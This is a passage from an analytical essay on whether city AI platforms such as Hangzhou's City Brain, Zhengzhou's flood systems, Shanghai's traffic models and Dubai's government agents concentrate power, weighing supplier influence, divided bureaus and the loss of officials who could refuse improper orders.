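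The Indian case is strong evidence that reorganising a city around joint projects can take power from elected councils. It is weaker evidence that city platforms do the same, because the companies also built roads, parks and sewers, and councils lost power through the companies' founding documents. The case is still relevant because a platform covering several departments also needs a body to run it, and whoever writes that body's rules can leave the council out.

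A city can also adopt software without a founding document for its council to debate. *Governing by Algorithm*, an opinion essay in Liberal Currents, argues that mayors and agencies increasingly make policy through purchasing contracts and pilot projects instead of new laws. It distinguishes between software that comes between people and their government, by sorting complaints or screening benefit claims, and software that schedules inspections, which usually replaces a manager the public had little chance to question. Traffic-light timing is closer to scheduling inspections, so automating it barely reduces residents' influence. A platform that also decides which complaints a department sees first would reduce it more.

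Rio de Janeiro's operations centre joined systems more loosely. In its early years, the agencies shared a control room but still acted on alerts themselves. This arrangement lets a mayor see all the agencies at once and probably gives the mayor some influence, because no agency can claim not to have seen what was on the control room's screens. But a state fire department or an electricity company does not come under the mayor's authority by sending staff to the mayor's building, and Rio's mayor, unlike Hangzhou's, could not decide the promotions of everyone in the room.

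### How a supplier could gain influence

A company that builds a platform has to make choices that the city may not notice. Suppose ten cars, each with only a driver, are waiting at a junction, and a bus with 50 people on board is waiting on the cross street. One side has to wait another 30 seconds. If the software minimises the total delay to vehicles, it holds the bus, which adds 30 vehicle-seconds of delay instead of 300. If it minimises the total delay to people, it holds the cars, which adds 300 person-seconds instead of 1,500. A council could debate whether buses should come first, but if nobody raises the question, an engineer at the company decides it by choosing which delay the software minimises.

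Once the system is running, the city often needs the company's help to change it. Officials who can't read the program have to ask the company that would do the work whether a change is possible and what it would cost. Jieutsa's *The status quo* studied Quebec's municipalities through 77 documents and interviews with 13 municipal leaders and managers, six of them elected. It concludes that AI gradually becomes part of a city's routine, settling some decisions in advance and influencing what officials regard as a problem. Cities depend on outside firms to design, deploy and maintain the algorithms, with little involvement from residents.

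A company that serves many cities has further advantages. *One AI to rule them all* (Cugurullo, 2021) reports that Alibaba's City Brain was operating in more than twenty cities, including Kuala Lumpur. If a supplier has twenty customers of equal size and one leaves, the supplier loses 5% of that business, while the city loses its whole platform. The supplier also has more experience with these contracts, having negotiated twenty of them while each city has negotiated one. If the company uses the same default settings everywhere, one engineer's choice about buses could affect traffic in twenty cities.

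The supplier can then offer to take on another service. It already holds the city's data and knows the city's staff, so it can probably do the job more cheaply than a newcomer. *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (Neff, 2025) describes a similar pattern in the wider technology industry. Amazon began by selling books and went on to rent computing power to other companies, and two American firms now control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. The essay is about AI in general, but its point applies to cities because a city platform has to run on someone's computers. The Alibaba group sells both the platform and the cloud service.

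The closest thing to direct evidence of outside firms steering cities comes from India. Zérah found that teams of consultants copied models they had devised in Delhi offices, which made it hard for city officials, and even harder for councillors, to insist on what their own city needed. The consultants advised on the programme but did not own the systems, so a platform company might have had more influence still.

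In Hangzhou, by contrast, the relationship looks more like a contractor working for a client than a company running a city. City Brain followed an April 2016 request from the city administration for help with traffic (Galeota Lanza 2024, *The City of Algorithms*). According to Lin and Wang, programmers can't start work until a department has decided what problem it wants to solve. The transport department wanted to reduce rush-hour congestion, so programmers wrote a program to do that. They made much less progress on the social credit system, which rates people's conduct, because officials had not yet agreed on the scores or the punishments. In both cases officials set the aim, and the government also supplied most of the data.

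Hangzhou is an unusual customer, though. Alibaba uses the city to show its platform to the rest of the world, as Galeota Lanza observes, so the company has a lot to lose from a quarrel there. A small city with no engineers of its own would be in a much weaker position.

Suppliers can have influence over a city even when its systems are separate, and joining the systems could make this worse. Jieutsa found that Quebec's municipalities depended on outside firms even though they use separate tools to find potholes, forecast water use and adjust traffic lights. Each of those tools covers only one job, but a firm that supplies a joint platform has the same kind of influence over several services at once and can set the terms on which they share data.

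The evidence supports a limited version of this argument, in which suppliers shape the options officials see and the details nobody checks. A much stronger case would need an example of a supplier using its position to push a city into a decision its officials did not want.

### One AI to rule them all

Cugurullo makes the boldest claim, that power is gathering in the AI itself. In an ordinary city, he argues, an environment bureau and a public safety department have different staff who affect different places. Chinese cities are replacing this variety with a single AI.

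1. A platform is modular, meaning that its owner can always add another domain.
2. Data from all the domains blend together, and people can use them for purposes that have nothing to do with where they came from.
3. Few people can understand the resulting system, although it holds a great deal of information about them.
4. As software takes over work that people used to do, the power to govern the city concentrates in one AI, which operates in many cities.

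The growth of Alibaba's City Brain supports the first premise. Alibaba extended it beyond traffic with a component called Environment Brain, which predicts how much waste a city will produce, how much solar power it can generate and the size of companies' carbon footprints. Health care, supply chains and finance followed. Cugurullo writes that the expansion "does not stop".

His reason is that it is always technically possible to add components compatible with the existing ones. That shows only that the platform can keep growing. To add a domain, a city has to persuade a department to share its data, pay for sensors and decide what the software is for. If the software will operate equipment, the department also has to accept its commands. Growth can stall at any of these points. Even in traffic, where City Brain started, progress took time. Galeota Lanza reports that by 2018 it covered three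 districts and 1,300 traffic lights, about a quarter of the intersections in that area.

The new domains also differ from the first in what the platform does. Predicting a company's carbon footprint gives nobody control over its factory.

The more modest premise that platforms tend to grow would be easier to defend. Each new domain can reuse the sensors, computers and data that the city has already paid for, and officials have reasons to want the platforms to grow. In Hangzhou, uploading more data improves officials' appraisals. This growth could stop, but nobody involved has much reason to stop it. Even without endless growth, control of traffic, electricity and emergency services would be enough to raise the worry about power.

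The second premise, about blending, has the best support. Hangzhou's shared database exists so that departments can use one another's records. Such sharing makes it easier to use a system or its data for something other than its original purpose, which is called function creep. In 2022, for example, officials in Zhengzhou used pandemic health codes to keep a troubled bank's customers at home. But people had to choose that new purpose, so blending data gives more power to the officials who can search it and does not by itself give any to the AI.

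The effect on power also depends on who fails to understand the system. Most residents never understood how their city timed its traffic lights, even when engineers did it on paper. If the supplier's engineers understand the platform and city officials do not, the supplier gains influence. If nobody understands it, nobody can reliably direct it towards a goal. That would be dangerous, but control would be lost rather than concentrated. Cugurullo's claim that the AI "knows everything" about residents also equates storing records with knowing what is in them.

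The largest gap in this argument is the step from performing a task to holding power. City Brain recognises 12 types of traffic incident and, according to Alibaba's figures, processes more than 2,500 incidents a day. Somebody had to choose those 12 types and decide what should happen when the software finds one. If a police chief tells engineers to prioritise buses and the lights change to match, the chief has the power in Stead and Hobbs's sense, however many lights the software operates. Cugurullo himself accepts that City Brain could not work without Alibaba's programmers and analysts.

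Lifts went through a similar change. When buttons replaced lift operators, the operators lost the ability to refuse a passenger. That ability passed to whoever could lock the lift or decide which floors the buttons would reach, not to the lift itself. Cugurullo is right that departments lose power when software takes over their work, and he may be right that they are losing it quickly. That power goes to the officials or suppliers who can change the software's settings.

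He also describes the AI as ruling "over many cities", but using the same product in both cities does not give the mayor of Hangzhou authority over a traffic official in Kuala Lumpur. If anyone could give instructions to all of those cities at once, it would be Alibaba, and only if it kept enough control over each city's system after installing it.

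## The case that city governments stay divided

Many of the people who study or run China's city platforms doubt that the platforms actually connect departments, though supporters and critics both assume they do. The doubters mostly complain about performance and say little about power. But their complaints are relevant to power, because an office can't direct departments through a platform if most of those departments supply old or useless data.

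Agencies can also share a screen without sharing a chain of command. A police officer, a power engineer and an ambulance dispatcher can look at the same map but have separate budgets and bosses. Someone who sees a flooded road on that map still has to persuade whoever controls the barrier to lower it.

### Bureaus with two superiors

Lin and Wang trace the problem to the Soviet model that China followed when it set up its city administrations. Authority runs along vertical lines (*tiao*), from a ministry in Beijing through a provincial department to a city bureau, and horizontal lines (*kuai*), from the city's party secretary and mayor to all the city's bureaus. A health bureau answers to both. The ministry sets its technical rules, while the city usually funds it and has the main say over its head's career. The balance varies by bureau, and weather bureaus, for example, answer mainly to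 the national weather service.

If the mayor's data bureau asks the health bureau for each hospital's daily bed numbers, the health bureau has several reasons to withhold them. It may keep the numbers in software that the ministry chose and the city's database can't read. If patients' records leak, the health bureau will probably take the blame. The numbers may also show that the hospitals are fuller than the bureau has admitted. Refusing openly would be risky where uploads count towards promotion, as they do in Hangzhou, so it is safer to send the data a month late or leave out the most useful columns. Lin and Wang describe the result as "data islands".

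Companies also keep city data divided. Zhang Xu'e and colleagues (2023), writing in the Chinese journal *Urban Insight*, report that some firms won't share data with local governments, while others connect to government systems and then monopolise the data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Huawei each sell a city brain, and the four are incompatible. Even when a company shares its data, the city may struggle to use it. Lin and Wang found that Alibaba's data followed different specifications from the government's and needed a lot of processing first.

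### Blood clots in Qingdao

On 25 May 2022 the port city of Qingdao held a public consultation on its city brain, the City Cloud Brain. Zhang Yan, the head of the city's data bureau, began by saying that the platform had connected 154 systems and more than 230,000 video feeds, and that it handled over 14,000 city problems a day (Qingdao Daily, 2022).

Yang Shoubin, an investor and member of the city's political advisory body, found that districts and departments had built separate and often duplicate systems with different standards. He compared the barriers between them to blood clots that stopped data from reaching the brain and commands from reaching the rest of the city. Li Zhen, another member, who runs a technology investment company, said firms had to report the same information to district, city, provincial and national platforms, and sometimes more than once to the same platform.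 The repeated entries went into the City Cloud Brain.

Li also pointed out that Qingdao had 22 types of manhole cover belonging to more than 20 organisations, and that nobody could find an owner for a few defective ones. He proposed giving each cover a code and a sensor. A sensor can report that a cover is missing, but the city still has to decide who must replace it.

Several of the speakers ran companies that could profit from a new round of building, and Yang's remedy was a version 2.0 of the platform. Zhang Yan, the bureau head, had more reason to defend the existing one, which makes Zhang's admissions more telling. Zhang conceded that some departments had been slow to change how they worked, that data arrived late, that connections between systems were unstable and that older records had gaps.

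Other cities had similar trouble. At the end of 2019, China's economic planning agency rated only 8.4% of the country's smart cities as mature and over 43% as being at a preliminary stage, according to the South China Morning Post's *China floods*. The World of Chinese's *New Cities, Old Problems*, which looks back on ten years of pilot projects, reports that bureaus often struggle to share information because they have no standard rules for storing it. It also describes cities copying one another's plans with little thought for their own needs.

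### Data that arrives too late

Zhang Xu'e and colleagues argue that city brains fail more because information is shared late than because it isn't shared at all. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. In their model, a user needs information from two suppliers at once, and either one alone is not much use. For example, a driver who wants to know whether a tunnel is safe might need both the weather bureau's forecast and the tunnel operator's reading of the water level.

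The model has two stable outcomes. In one, suppliers provide data and people use it. In the other, neither happens, and nobody gains by being the first to change. A department has little reason to update records no one looks at, and people ignore them because they are out of date.

Delay can push a city from the first outcome towards the second. When the platform is overloaded or its data is poor, users spend longer searching, until the answer is no longer worth the time it takes to find. The supplier suffers no visible loss in the short run, so a bureau that sends its figures late may never feel the effects of the delay.

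The central formula closely resembles a theorem that the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983. The theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only their own price limit. If it is uncertain whether a deal is worth making, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that every worthwhile deal happens without an outside subsidy. This is a good reason to expect that departments won't share enough without orders or rewards. It is less useful for explaining delays, because the formula has no term for time. Zhang Xu'e and colleagues also didn't test the model on data from a real city. Their claim about delay is plausible, but they assumed it rather than deriving it from the model.

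### The Zhengzhou flood

Zhengzhou, a city of 10 million people and the capital of Henan province, had two systems designed for heavy rain. An affiliate of a state-owned aerospace company installed the first in December 2020. Its sensors measured water levels, and its software was supposed to alert the relevant departments to danger. It could also draw on several bureaus' databases, including weather and river data, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. On paper, the city had already pooled those bureaus' data.

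The second system monitored the Jingguang Road tunnel, a mile-long, four-lane highway tunnel in a low-lying part of the city. Two months before the flood, the provincial government was promoting it as a "smart tunnel", as Bradsher (2021) reported in *Flood Deaths in China Show Road Risks From Climate Change*. Its sensors could locate any person or vehicle and monitor the pumps, and an AI system could analyse problems and suggest solutions.

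On 20 July 2021, 624.1 millimetres of rain fell at Zhengzhou's national weather station, almost as much as the city gets in an average year. The weather bureau issued five red alerts, the highest level, but the city did not suspend schools or traffic. Xinhua's interview with the investigators (2022) and Sixth Tone's *Officials 'Deliberately' Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds* give the timeline from the official inquiry.

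| Time on 20 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:00 to 15:00 | Over 90% of the deaths and disappearances in Zhengzhou's four hill districts occur |
| 16:01 | The weather bureau issues its fifth red alert |
| 16:16 | Officials close the tunnel, with floodwater already pouring in |
| 16:30 | The city declares its highest level of emergency response |
| 17:30 | Most of the tunnel is under water |

Six people drowned in the tunnel, and the water covered 247 cars. Another 14 died on the subway after floodwater broke through a wall at a rail yard and ran into the subway tunnels. The subway company responded late and made mistakes in directing the trains. Across Zhengzhou and the towns it administers, 380 people died or disappeared.

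One survivor, Yang Junkui, was a former commando who drove for a ride-hailing company. He told reporters that the government and his employer had sent automated warnings of heavy rain to his phone early that afternoon. But nobody had closed the road, and on his way home he drove into the tunnel, where he pulled other drivers out of the water.

A week later, the South China Morning Post reported that it was still unclear whether the two systems had failed to raise the alarm or officials had failed to act on it. The State Council's investigators did not settle the question in their interview with Xinhua. They mentioned technology only in a list of the city's weaknesses, and put most of the blame on its leaders.

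Those leaders had assumed that rain in northern China would not be very heavy and that the main danger came from the Yellow River and the reservoirs. They took no decisive action on 17 or 18 July, when there was still time to prepare. On the 20th, no city leader was in the command centre at the critical time. Most were out visiting trouble spots, where some ran into one another, and others got stuck on the roads.

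The investigators also blamed the way the city had divided the work. Zhengzhou had four command bodies, one each for floods and drought, urban flooding, weather disasters and geological disasters. The flood and drought body had four offices. The investigators said that everyone was in charge and nobody did the job properly. Different departments issued different warnings, and the city had no effective procedure for acting on forecasts. It had also neglected its drains. Only 32% of the money invested in a scheme to absorb rainwater went on relevant work, while nearly 56% went on landscaping and greenery.

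Lin and Wang's account of Zhengzhou, in which vertical and horizontal lines blocked the flow of information, explains only part of what happened. The most important information, that an extreme storm was under way, reached the city government five times. The party secretary and the mayor had the authority to act on it and didn't. The party secretary, Xu Liyi, had been mayor of Hangzhou from 2017 to 2019, while City Brain was expanding there. Better sensors in the city would have made little difference to most of the victims, since 251 of the 380 were in the hill districts, where flash floods swept through villages and small towns.

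So the flood is good evidence that pooled data does not produce a working chain of command. It is weaker evidence that power in Zhengzhou was dispersed, because leaders can hold a lot of power and fail to use it. The inquiry also pushed toward concentrating power. Deaths caused by divided government are a strong argument for dividing it less, and the investigators recommended a unified and authoritative emergency command led by the city's top leaders.

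### What officials choose to do with a platform

A department that shares its data promptly may still use the platform for only part of its work. Political scientists call this selective implementation. Officials carry out the policies their superiors judge them on and neglect the others. In Hangzhou, for example, Lin and Wang saw the city give disease control and policing priority over welfare. During the pandemic, local officials lost appraisal points if they failed to suppress rumours or trace infected people. Lin and Wang compare this to Suzanne Scoggins's finding that Chinese police tend to put preventing protests ahead of the harder work of investigating crimes.

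A 2021 study described in The World of Chinese found a similar imbalance across Chinese smart cities. They scored well on governance, which includes public security and online services, and worst on the environment and the economy. Appraisals may explain part of this gap, but putting services online is also much easier than cleaning up rivers.

Officials can also meet a target without doing what it was meant to measure. Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Hopes and Fears for Urban Digital Governance*, brought together more than 20 Chinese scholars to discuss what could go wrong with digital government. The worry that won the most votes was that cities were spending more and more on it for limited results. In one example, officials had to approve permits within a set number of days, and some local governments did the work offline before entering the application in the system, which made approval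 appear instant. Some community apps had targets for registrations and page views, which gave local staff more work without improving service for residents.

Officials' neglect of welfare mostly doesn't count against the claim that platforms concentrate power. An official who ignores welfare because it won't bring a promotion is closely following the priorities of superiors. If those superiors started to reward welfare visits, the same official would probably use the same platform to arrange them. During Covid, Hangzhou's departments quickly worked together on something their leaders cared about. The city put officials from economic planning, health and the police on one health-code team, along with the companies behind DingTalk, a workplace app, and Alipay, a payment app.

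False figures are a better argument for the doubters. If a dashboard shows instant approvals while businesses wait as long as before, the mayor has less knowledge and control than the dashboard suggests.

The scholars in the discussion group also feared that technology could make government more hierarchical while leaving the old divisions between departments in place, which they thought often happened. A platform could then let the mayor watch the police and the health bureau more closely without connecting the two, so the division between them would be little protection against the mayor.

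### Whether the divisions are shrinking

Critics can reply that platforms exist to remove these divisions, so complaints about isolated databases show that cities haven't finished the work. Zhang Xu'e and colleagues also describe a move toward integration. In their account, the first generation of city brains handled one domain, the second covers several but still suffers from data islands, and a future third would overcome them and make decisions by itself. In 2023 they placed China between the second and the third.

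By May 2025, Zhengzhou's city management bureau had sensors and cameras at 415 important points, covering 152 flood-prone stretches of road, 12 tunnels and 30 bridges and culverts. Zhengzhou Evening News (2025) reported that when water collects on a road, the system alerts the command centre and the person responsible for that spot. The bureau now shares weather information and camera footage with the weather bureau and the traffic police. A separate platform lets staff manage the equipment in the bureau's tunnels from one place.

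That September, the city management and weather bureaus assessed a coming storm together, Gu and Zhang (2025) reported in Zhengzhou Daily. The bureaus issued a joint flood warning at 16:00 on the 10th, 19 hours before the heaviest rain was due to start. The warning named roads to avoid, including parts of Jingguang Road, so drivers were given the forecast and the advice together, which had not happened in 2021.

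This is the city's own account of its progress, and the September storm was a mild test, with 80 to 120 millimetres of rain forecast in most places. The bureaus shared information and gave advice, but neither account describes one bureau gaining the right to give orders to the other. No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether departments across China share more than they used to, and the 2019 maturity figures are too old to show whether they do.

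Division between departments is an unreliable safeguard because it delays a rescue as readily as an abuse. It may also fail when an abuse needs only one department. In Zhengzhou, Covid officials misused health codes against a bank's customers less than a year after the city government could not get a tunnel closed in time. The officials did not need an integrated city government to do this, only control of the codes and a way to identify the customers.

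## How much the platforms do without people who could refuse

Zhengzhou's Covid officials misused the health codes without an integrated city government, but they still needed someone to change the codes, and that person could have refused. Departments can check one another, and the people inside a department can check whoever runs it, as long as the work can't be done without them. A platform that did the work itself would remove those people and their chance to refuse.

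### Refusal as a check on power

A mayor can't close a street alone. The order goes to a police chief, then to a control-room supervisor, then to officers with cones, and any of them can balk. Rulers have always needed such people, hence Stead and Hobbs's worry about loyal AI systems. (Applied to soldiers, the argument is the usual starting point for fears of AI-assisted coups.)

Officials rarely refuse an order openly, because they can be fired for it. An unwilling official is more likely to ask for the order in writing, lose the file, do the job badly or tell a journalist. Most of these tactics work because a superior can't easily tell reluctance from incompetence.

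Software can weaken the check by taking over somebody's job, or by leaving the person in the job and making any delay visible. Hangzhou's ambulance software, for example, phones a crew that has not set out within a minute. Shanghai Municipal Government's 2026 procurement document *上海交通运行和应急指挥系统(2026年升级改造)项目工程建设采购需求* describes an upgrade to the city's transport and emergency command system that adds a way to trace how staff handled each incident. Such a record helps the city learn what went wrong after a bad crash, but it would also expose an officer who was slow to clear a peaceful crowd.

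People who could refuse often don't. The bank customers' codes turned red even though people were involved. The case for keeping people involved is only that some of them sometimes refuse.

### Traffic lights

Traffic lights are the clearest case of software operating equipment by itself. In Beijing's Haidian district, a large AI model analyses the queues at junctions and can produce about 200 signal plans in 50 seconds, according to Huanqiu's news report on "AI traffic lights", *AI红绿灯,来了!堵车时,绿灯会变长*. The system runs at 19 junctions and lengthens the green light by one to 15 seconds when a junction is congested. Nobody can review four plans a second, so human control has moved to whoever set the 15-second limit.

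The two-minute resets at Hangzhou's expressway entrances are good evidence that some of the city's traffic lights run automatically, but it is unclear how many do. At the launch of City Brain 2.0 in September 2018, a senior police official, Jing Zhi, gave a figure of 1,300 lights. TechNode (2018) reported that AI controlled them, but Alizila's *Alibaba Cloud Launched ‘ET City Brain 2.0’ in Hangzhou*, published on Alibaba's own news site, reported only that they were in the area the system covered. As Hefei shows, a city can watch many junctions whose lights it can't change remotely.

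Shanghai's model may mostly provide advice. In the one case that the Shanghai Municipal Government describes in detail, the model traced congestion near Changhai Hospital to a full hospital car park. The city responded with a tidal lane, which changes direction with the flow of traffic, and average speeds there rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h. People have to mark such a lane and put up its signs, so the model diagnosed the problem but did not carry out the fix. The police planned to extend the model from 360 intersections to 1,800 by the end of October 2026.

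Shanghai's traffic police want algorithms to adjust signals as traffic changes, as well as support officers' decisions, according to their requirements for a 2026 upgrade of their enforcement system. They also want AI to detect traffic offences, partly to reduce human interference and make enforcement fairer. Automatic detection would prevent officers from letting off friends, but also from refusing to fine drivers on their way to a protest.

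An improper order is more likely to involve something unusual, such as closing a road or holding back traffic around a demonstration, than a few extra seconds of green, which give nobody much power. Automatic control is weakest in unusual conditions. ITU lists the response to exceptional conditions among the remaining limitations of the signal system in Beijing's Tongzhou district, and stresses the need for human oversight. Zhang (2020), in *【2020指尖城市】武汉*, reports that Wuhan's traffic police call their method "intelligent plus manual". Their signals adapt to ordinary traffic, but after a sudden incident the software raises an alert and the control centre changes the lights. For now, people seem most likely to remain involved in the cases where their refusal would matter.

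### Crews and patrols

Automatic dispatch in Hangzhou covers the police as well as ambulances. Lin and Wang report that City Brain can detect a road accident and call out police and emergency services within 20 seconds. It can also trace a getaway car's route in real time and alert the police. Both claims come from a 2017 article in the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, so they are better evidence of what the system was supposed to do than of how often it did it. By September 2018 more than 200 traffic officers were receiving alerts on their phones.

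Zhang reports that "one-key dispatch" in Wuhan covers 2,600 traffic police and 200 emergency vehicles. "One-key" refers only to sending the order. Somebody still has to drive each vehicle, and the officers who arrive at a scene can use their own judgement about what to do.

Automatic dispatch removes people in the middle of the chain, who may be the best placed to notice an abuse. Suppose a police chief tries to harass a family by sending patrols to its home on one pretext after another. Each patrol sees only a single visit with a plausible reason, but a dispatcher who sends the tenth patrol to the same address sees the pattern. If software sends the patrols, the officers can still refuse, but they have less reason to than a dispatcher would.

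### Electricity

Control of electricity would matter more than control of traffic lights, because losing power harms people almost at once. The original plans for City Brain included control of electricity. China National Radio reported at the launch in October 2016 that the first step was to turn the city's traffic, energy and water infrastructure into data. It said the system would allocate public resources automatically and eventually become a "super artificial intelligence" capable of governing the city.

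Lin and Wang found something much more modest in Hangzhou. The platform reads electricity use. After the pandemic shutdowns, officials used the readings to check which companies had resumed production. They also use them to decide when a social worker should visit an old person who lives alone. In the second case, the platform only sends a message to someone who then makes the visit.

Wang and colleagues claim more in their UN-Habitat report, writing that the technology allows "precise oversight and allocation" in energy management and environmental monitoring. Oversight fits what Lin and Wang describe, but allocation could mean either a forecast that helps a power company plan for the evening or a command that cuts off a district's power.

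It is therefore still unclear whether any city platform can switch off somebody's electricity. Many modern meters contain a switch that the utility can open remotely, so the answer depends on who can send the command. A control-room screen would look the same in each of three cases. The platform might receive a copy of the meter readings but be unable to send anything back. It might be able to send a request that an engineer at the utility would have to approve. Or it might be able to open the switch directly.

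A contract or technical specification that listed who can issue commands would settle the matter for a given city. Newspaper articles and conference speeches rarely include that detail, so the lack of a reported case is weak evidence that no platform can issue commands itself. If the utility's engineers must approve each request, they can refuse it, but this is a weak check in a city where the mayor can telephone their director.

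Research on automating the power supply has mostly had aims other than cutting off customers. Han and colleagues describe MORE, a controller that adjusts how a thermal power station burns its fuel to get more energy with less pollution. MORE controls the station's equipment directly, but it doesn't give city officials a way to cut off a customer.

### Water, air and ground

Environmental systems mostly produce alerts. China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) describes a program that monitors geological surveys for building projects. It had covered 1,743 projects and issued 2,434 risk warnings, and someone at the building site or overseeing it had to act on each one. Cities can operate some protective equipment remotely, such as Rio's hillside sirens and Zhengzhou's tunnel equipment, though in Zhengzhou staff operate it.

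| Domain | Highest degree with good evidence | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Operates equipment | Engineers who set the software's limits, and control-room staff in unusual events |
| Ambulances and patrols | Dispatches staff | The crews, though the software may record their delay |
| Electricity | Displays readings and sends alerts | Social workers who get the alerts, and the utility's staff unless the platform has a switch of its own |
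| Environment | Displays readings and sends alerts | Almost everyone who has to act on an alert |

There is the least evidence of automation in the domains where a person's refusal would protect residents most. That is reassuring about the platforms as people have described them, but much less so about electricity, where the descriptions give little detail.

### The people the platform still needs

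City Brain also relies on people for information that cameras cannot pick up. When Covid reached Hangzhou in early 2020, the district of Xiacheng alone mobilised more than 1,500 volunteers a day, known as "Wulin aunties". They patrolled around the clock to check on vehicles and travellers from Hubei province, where the outbreak had begun. One of them heard that a hotel guest from Wuhan had symptoms and reported him to the city's data bureau through a phone app.

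The city also uses grid workers, who each keep track of a small area of housing. Lin and Wang mention that this grid system had many problems when China used it to enforce its zero-Covid policy. Officials decide what each program is for, and contractors write and maintain it. Lin and Wang report that better information has greatly reduced the number of officers needed on the roads, but they give no reliable count from before and after.

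In *Between Hype and Reality*, Chu (2026) similarly argues that local government's progress with AI in general is limited by the strength of its workforce and operations. Supporters of city platforms might take that as a warning about performance. For anyone worried about power, it is partly good news, because such a system depends on its workers' cooperation.

But the aunties are a poor example of a check, because they are volunteers. One of them might choose not to report a neighbour's visitor, but people who dislike the work don't have to do it, and the district only had to find 1,500 people who were willing. Refusal protects residents when a job needs so many people, or such scarce skills, that the authorities can't do it with willing people alone. The fewer people a job takes, the easier it is to choose them for their loyalty, so automation could weaken the check long before it removes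 the last person.

### Six offices and one operator

A hypothetical example illustrates how much refusal could matter. Suppose a mayor wants to close the streets around a newspaper that has been investigating him. Six offices have to agree, and each has a probability of 0.8 of complying. If they decide independently, the order passes with probability 0.8⁶, or about 26%. If a platform lets one operator carry out the whole order, and that operator is as likely to comply as each office was, the probability rises to 80%, about three times as high.

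This overstates the difference for most cities because the six offices would not really decide independently. Their heads answer to the same mayor and watch what the others do. Suppose the six act together on a share *s* of orders, with a probability of 0.8 that they all comply and 0.2 that they all refuse. On the rest, they decide separately as before. The chance that an order passes is then 0.8*s* + 0.26(1 − *s*).

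| Share of orders on which the six act as one | Chance the order passes | Gap to the single operator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54 points |
| Half | 53% | 27 points |
| Nine in ten | 75% | 5 points |
| All | 80% | None |

The mayor could also dismiss and replace any office head who refuses. If each replacement is as likely to comply as the original head, an office blocks the order only when both refuse, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The probability that all six offices comply is then 0.96⁶, or about 78%, which is nearly as good for the mayor as having a single operator. But dismissals take time and attract attention, both of which could help the newspaper.

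So a platform should change least where officials already depend on one person. In Hangzhou, where the mayor's criticism can damage a department head's career, the six offices would be near the bottom of the table. In Kochi, where the elected mayor and the state government were at odds, they would be nearer the top, and a platform that let one office act for all of them would remove much more protection. The same software might therefore make a larger difference in a city where power is still divided, although most of the alarm about city platforms concerns China.

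The example also leaves out whether the order is legal. Suppose each office complies with 99% of ordinary instructions and half of plainly illegal ones. An ordinary instruction then gets through all six offices 94% of the time, compared with 99% for one operator, and an illegal one gets through less than 2% of the time, compared with 50%. On those numbers, six offices stop nearly all illegal orders, while blocking only about five percentage points more of the ordinary ones than a single operator would.

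The filter works only if officials can recognise an improper order. A request for a week of traffic records looks the same whether the mayor wants to plan a bus lane or find out who visited the newspaper. The calculation also ignores delay, and as the Zhengzhou flood showed, an order that arrives an hour late can be useless. If the software needs no operator, the 80% rises towards 100%, and only limits that somebody wrote into the program beforehand can still block an order.

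### What language-model agents add

Older software trained to time traffic lights can't schedule ambulances, and it may perform badly even in a different city. Han and colleagues argue that agents built on large language models could be much more flexible. In their account, an urban agent has no body but can reach a city's equipment and records through other software. It might read sensor data and the relevant regulations, break a goal into steps, use specialised programs for some of them, then write a report or issue a command.

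The research prototypes in the survey cover a wide range of work. LLMLight chooses which direction at a junction gets the next green light. PlanGPT helps draft policies and evaluate zoning. UrbanLLM splits a request about city services into smaller tasks and passes them to other AI models. In the survey's opening illustration, agents in several domains coordinate their decisions and take questions from officials and residents.

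This kind of agent could replace people whom earlier automation still needed. Hangzhou's programmers need a department to define its problem first, so an official who wanted something improper would have to explain it to them. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language would let the official skip that conversation. An agent could also handle work between departments, such as comparing records, drafting orders and following up on replies. Clerks and middle managers do most of that work now, and much of the quiet resistance described in the last section comes from them.

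An agent could also be a new obstacle if its designers trained it to decline unlawful instructions, or if the city required two departments to authorise any command that affects a named person. Either safeguard would depend on who can change the agent's settings. A mayor has to persuade, threaten or replace an engineer who refuses to cooperate, but if the mayor's office controls the agent's settings, it can make the agent comply without anyone else finding out.

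Han and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field was "still in its early stages". City Brain 3.0, which Hangzhou launched on 31 March that year, is far less ambitious than their illustration. It uses a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. China Daily describes a virtual police officer that helps residents with household registration, a mental-health assistant with 1.8 million users, and a program for medical insurance enquiries and transactions. These are mostly service-counter jobs. The insurance program comes closest to making a decision that affects someone, because a clerk who processes a claim can also delay it.

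By late 2026 many more cities were using agents, for broadly similar purposes. Lee (2026) gives examples in *Cities Worldwide Build and Scale AI Services*, a post on the blog of Nvidia, whose chips the projects use. A Spanish company has more than 150 deployments that handle appointments, municipal procedures and complaints. In Wrocław, Poland, a company is building one system to interpret existing camera feeds for traffic, safety and emergency response, and the system would serve as a shared record for all three. A Malaysian firm plans for its camera agents to support more than 17,000 cameras by 2027 and uses a traffic simulator to test signal timings. None of these examples clearly involves an agent that gives orders to several departments.

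Shanghai's procurement document is closer to that. It calls for a large model that can automatically generate emergency plans for the transport system and retrieve them when needed, along with a single map of the city's emergency resources. Whoever writes such a plan decides which crews go where and which stations close. The upgrade also includes decision support, which suggests that people will still choose whether to follow a plan. But in an emergency, a tired supervisor who already has a finished plan may not spend long looking for a better one.

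The most ambitious project is in Dubai, where the crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan, approved a "City AI Agent" on 18 November 2026. Saseendran reports in *Dubai launches “City AI Agent” to understand residents' needs and revolutionise services* that it is supposed to carry out tasks and coordinate procedures across the emirate's government. That agent is still a plan, but on the same day Sheikh Hamdan launched 93 specialised agents for staffing, finance and procurement, which work inside one system shared by 85 government bodies. The government expects these 93 agents to carry out more than 34 million tasks a year and save 812,000 working hours.

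Those figures come to about 86 seconds saved per task. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the total equals about 450 jobs, or about five in each government body, so the government is still far from running without staff. But the agents work in offices where refusal has always mattered. A finance clerk who won't pay a bill without a contract can stop a theft or a minister's favourite project. It is unclear whether Dubai's agents will approve payments themselves or only prepare them for someone else to approve. If they approve payments, Dubai will have automated a more important veto than any traffic engineer in Hangzhou held.

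## Whether joined services give new leverage over residents

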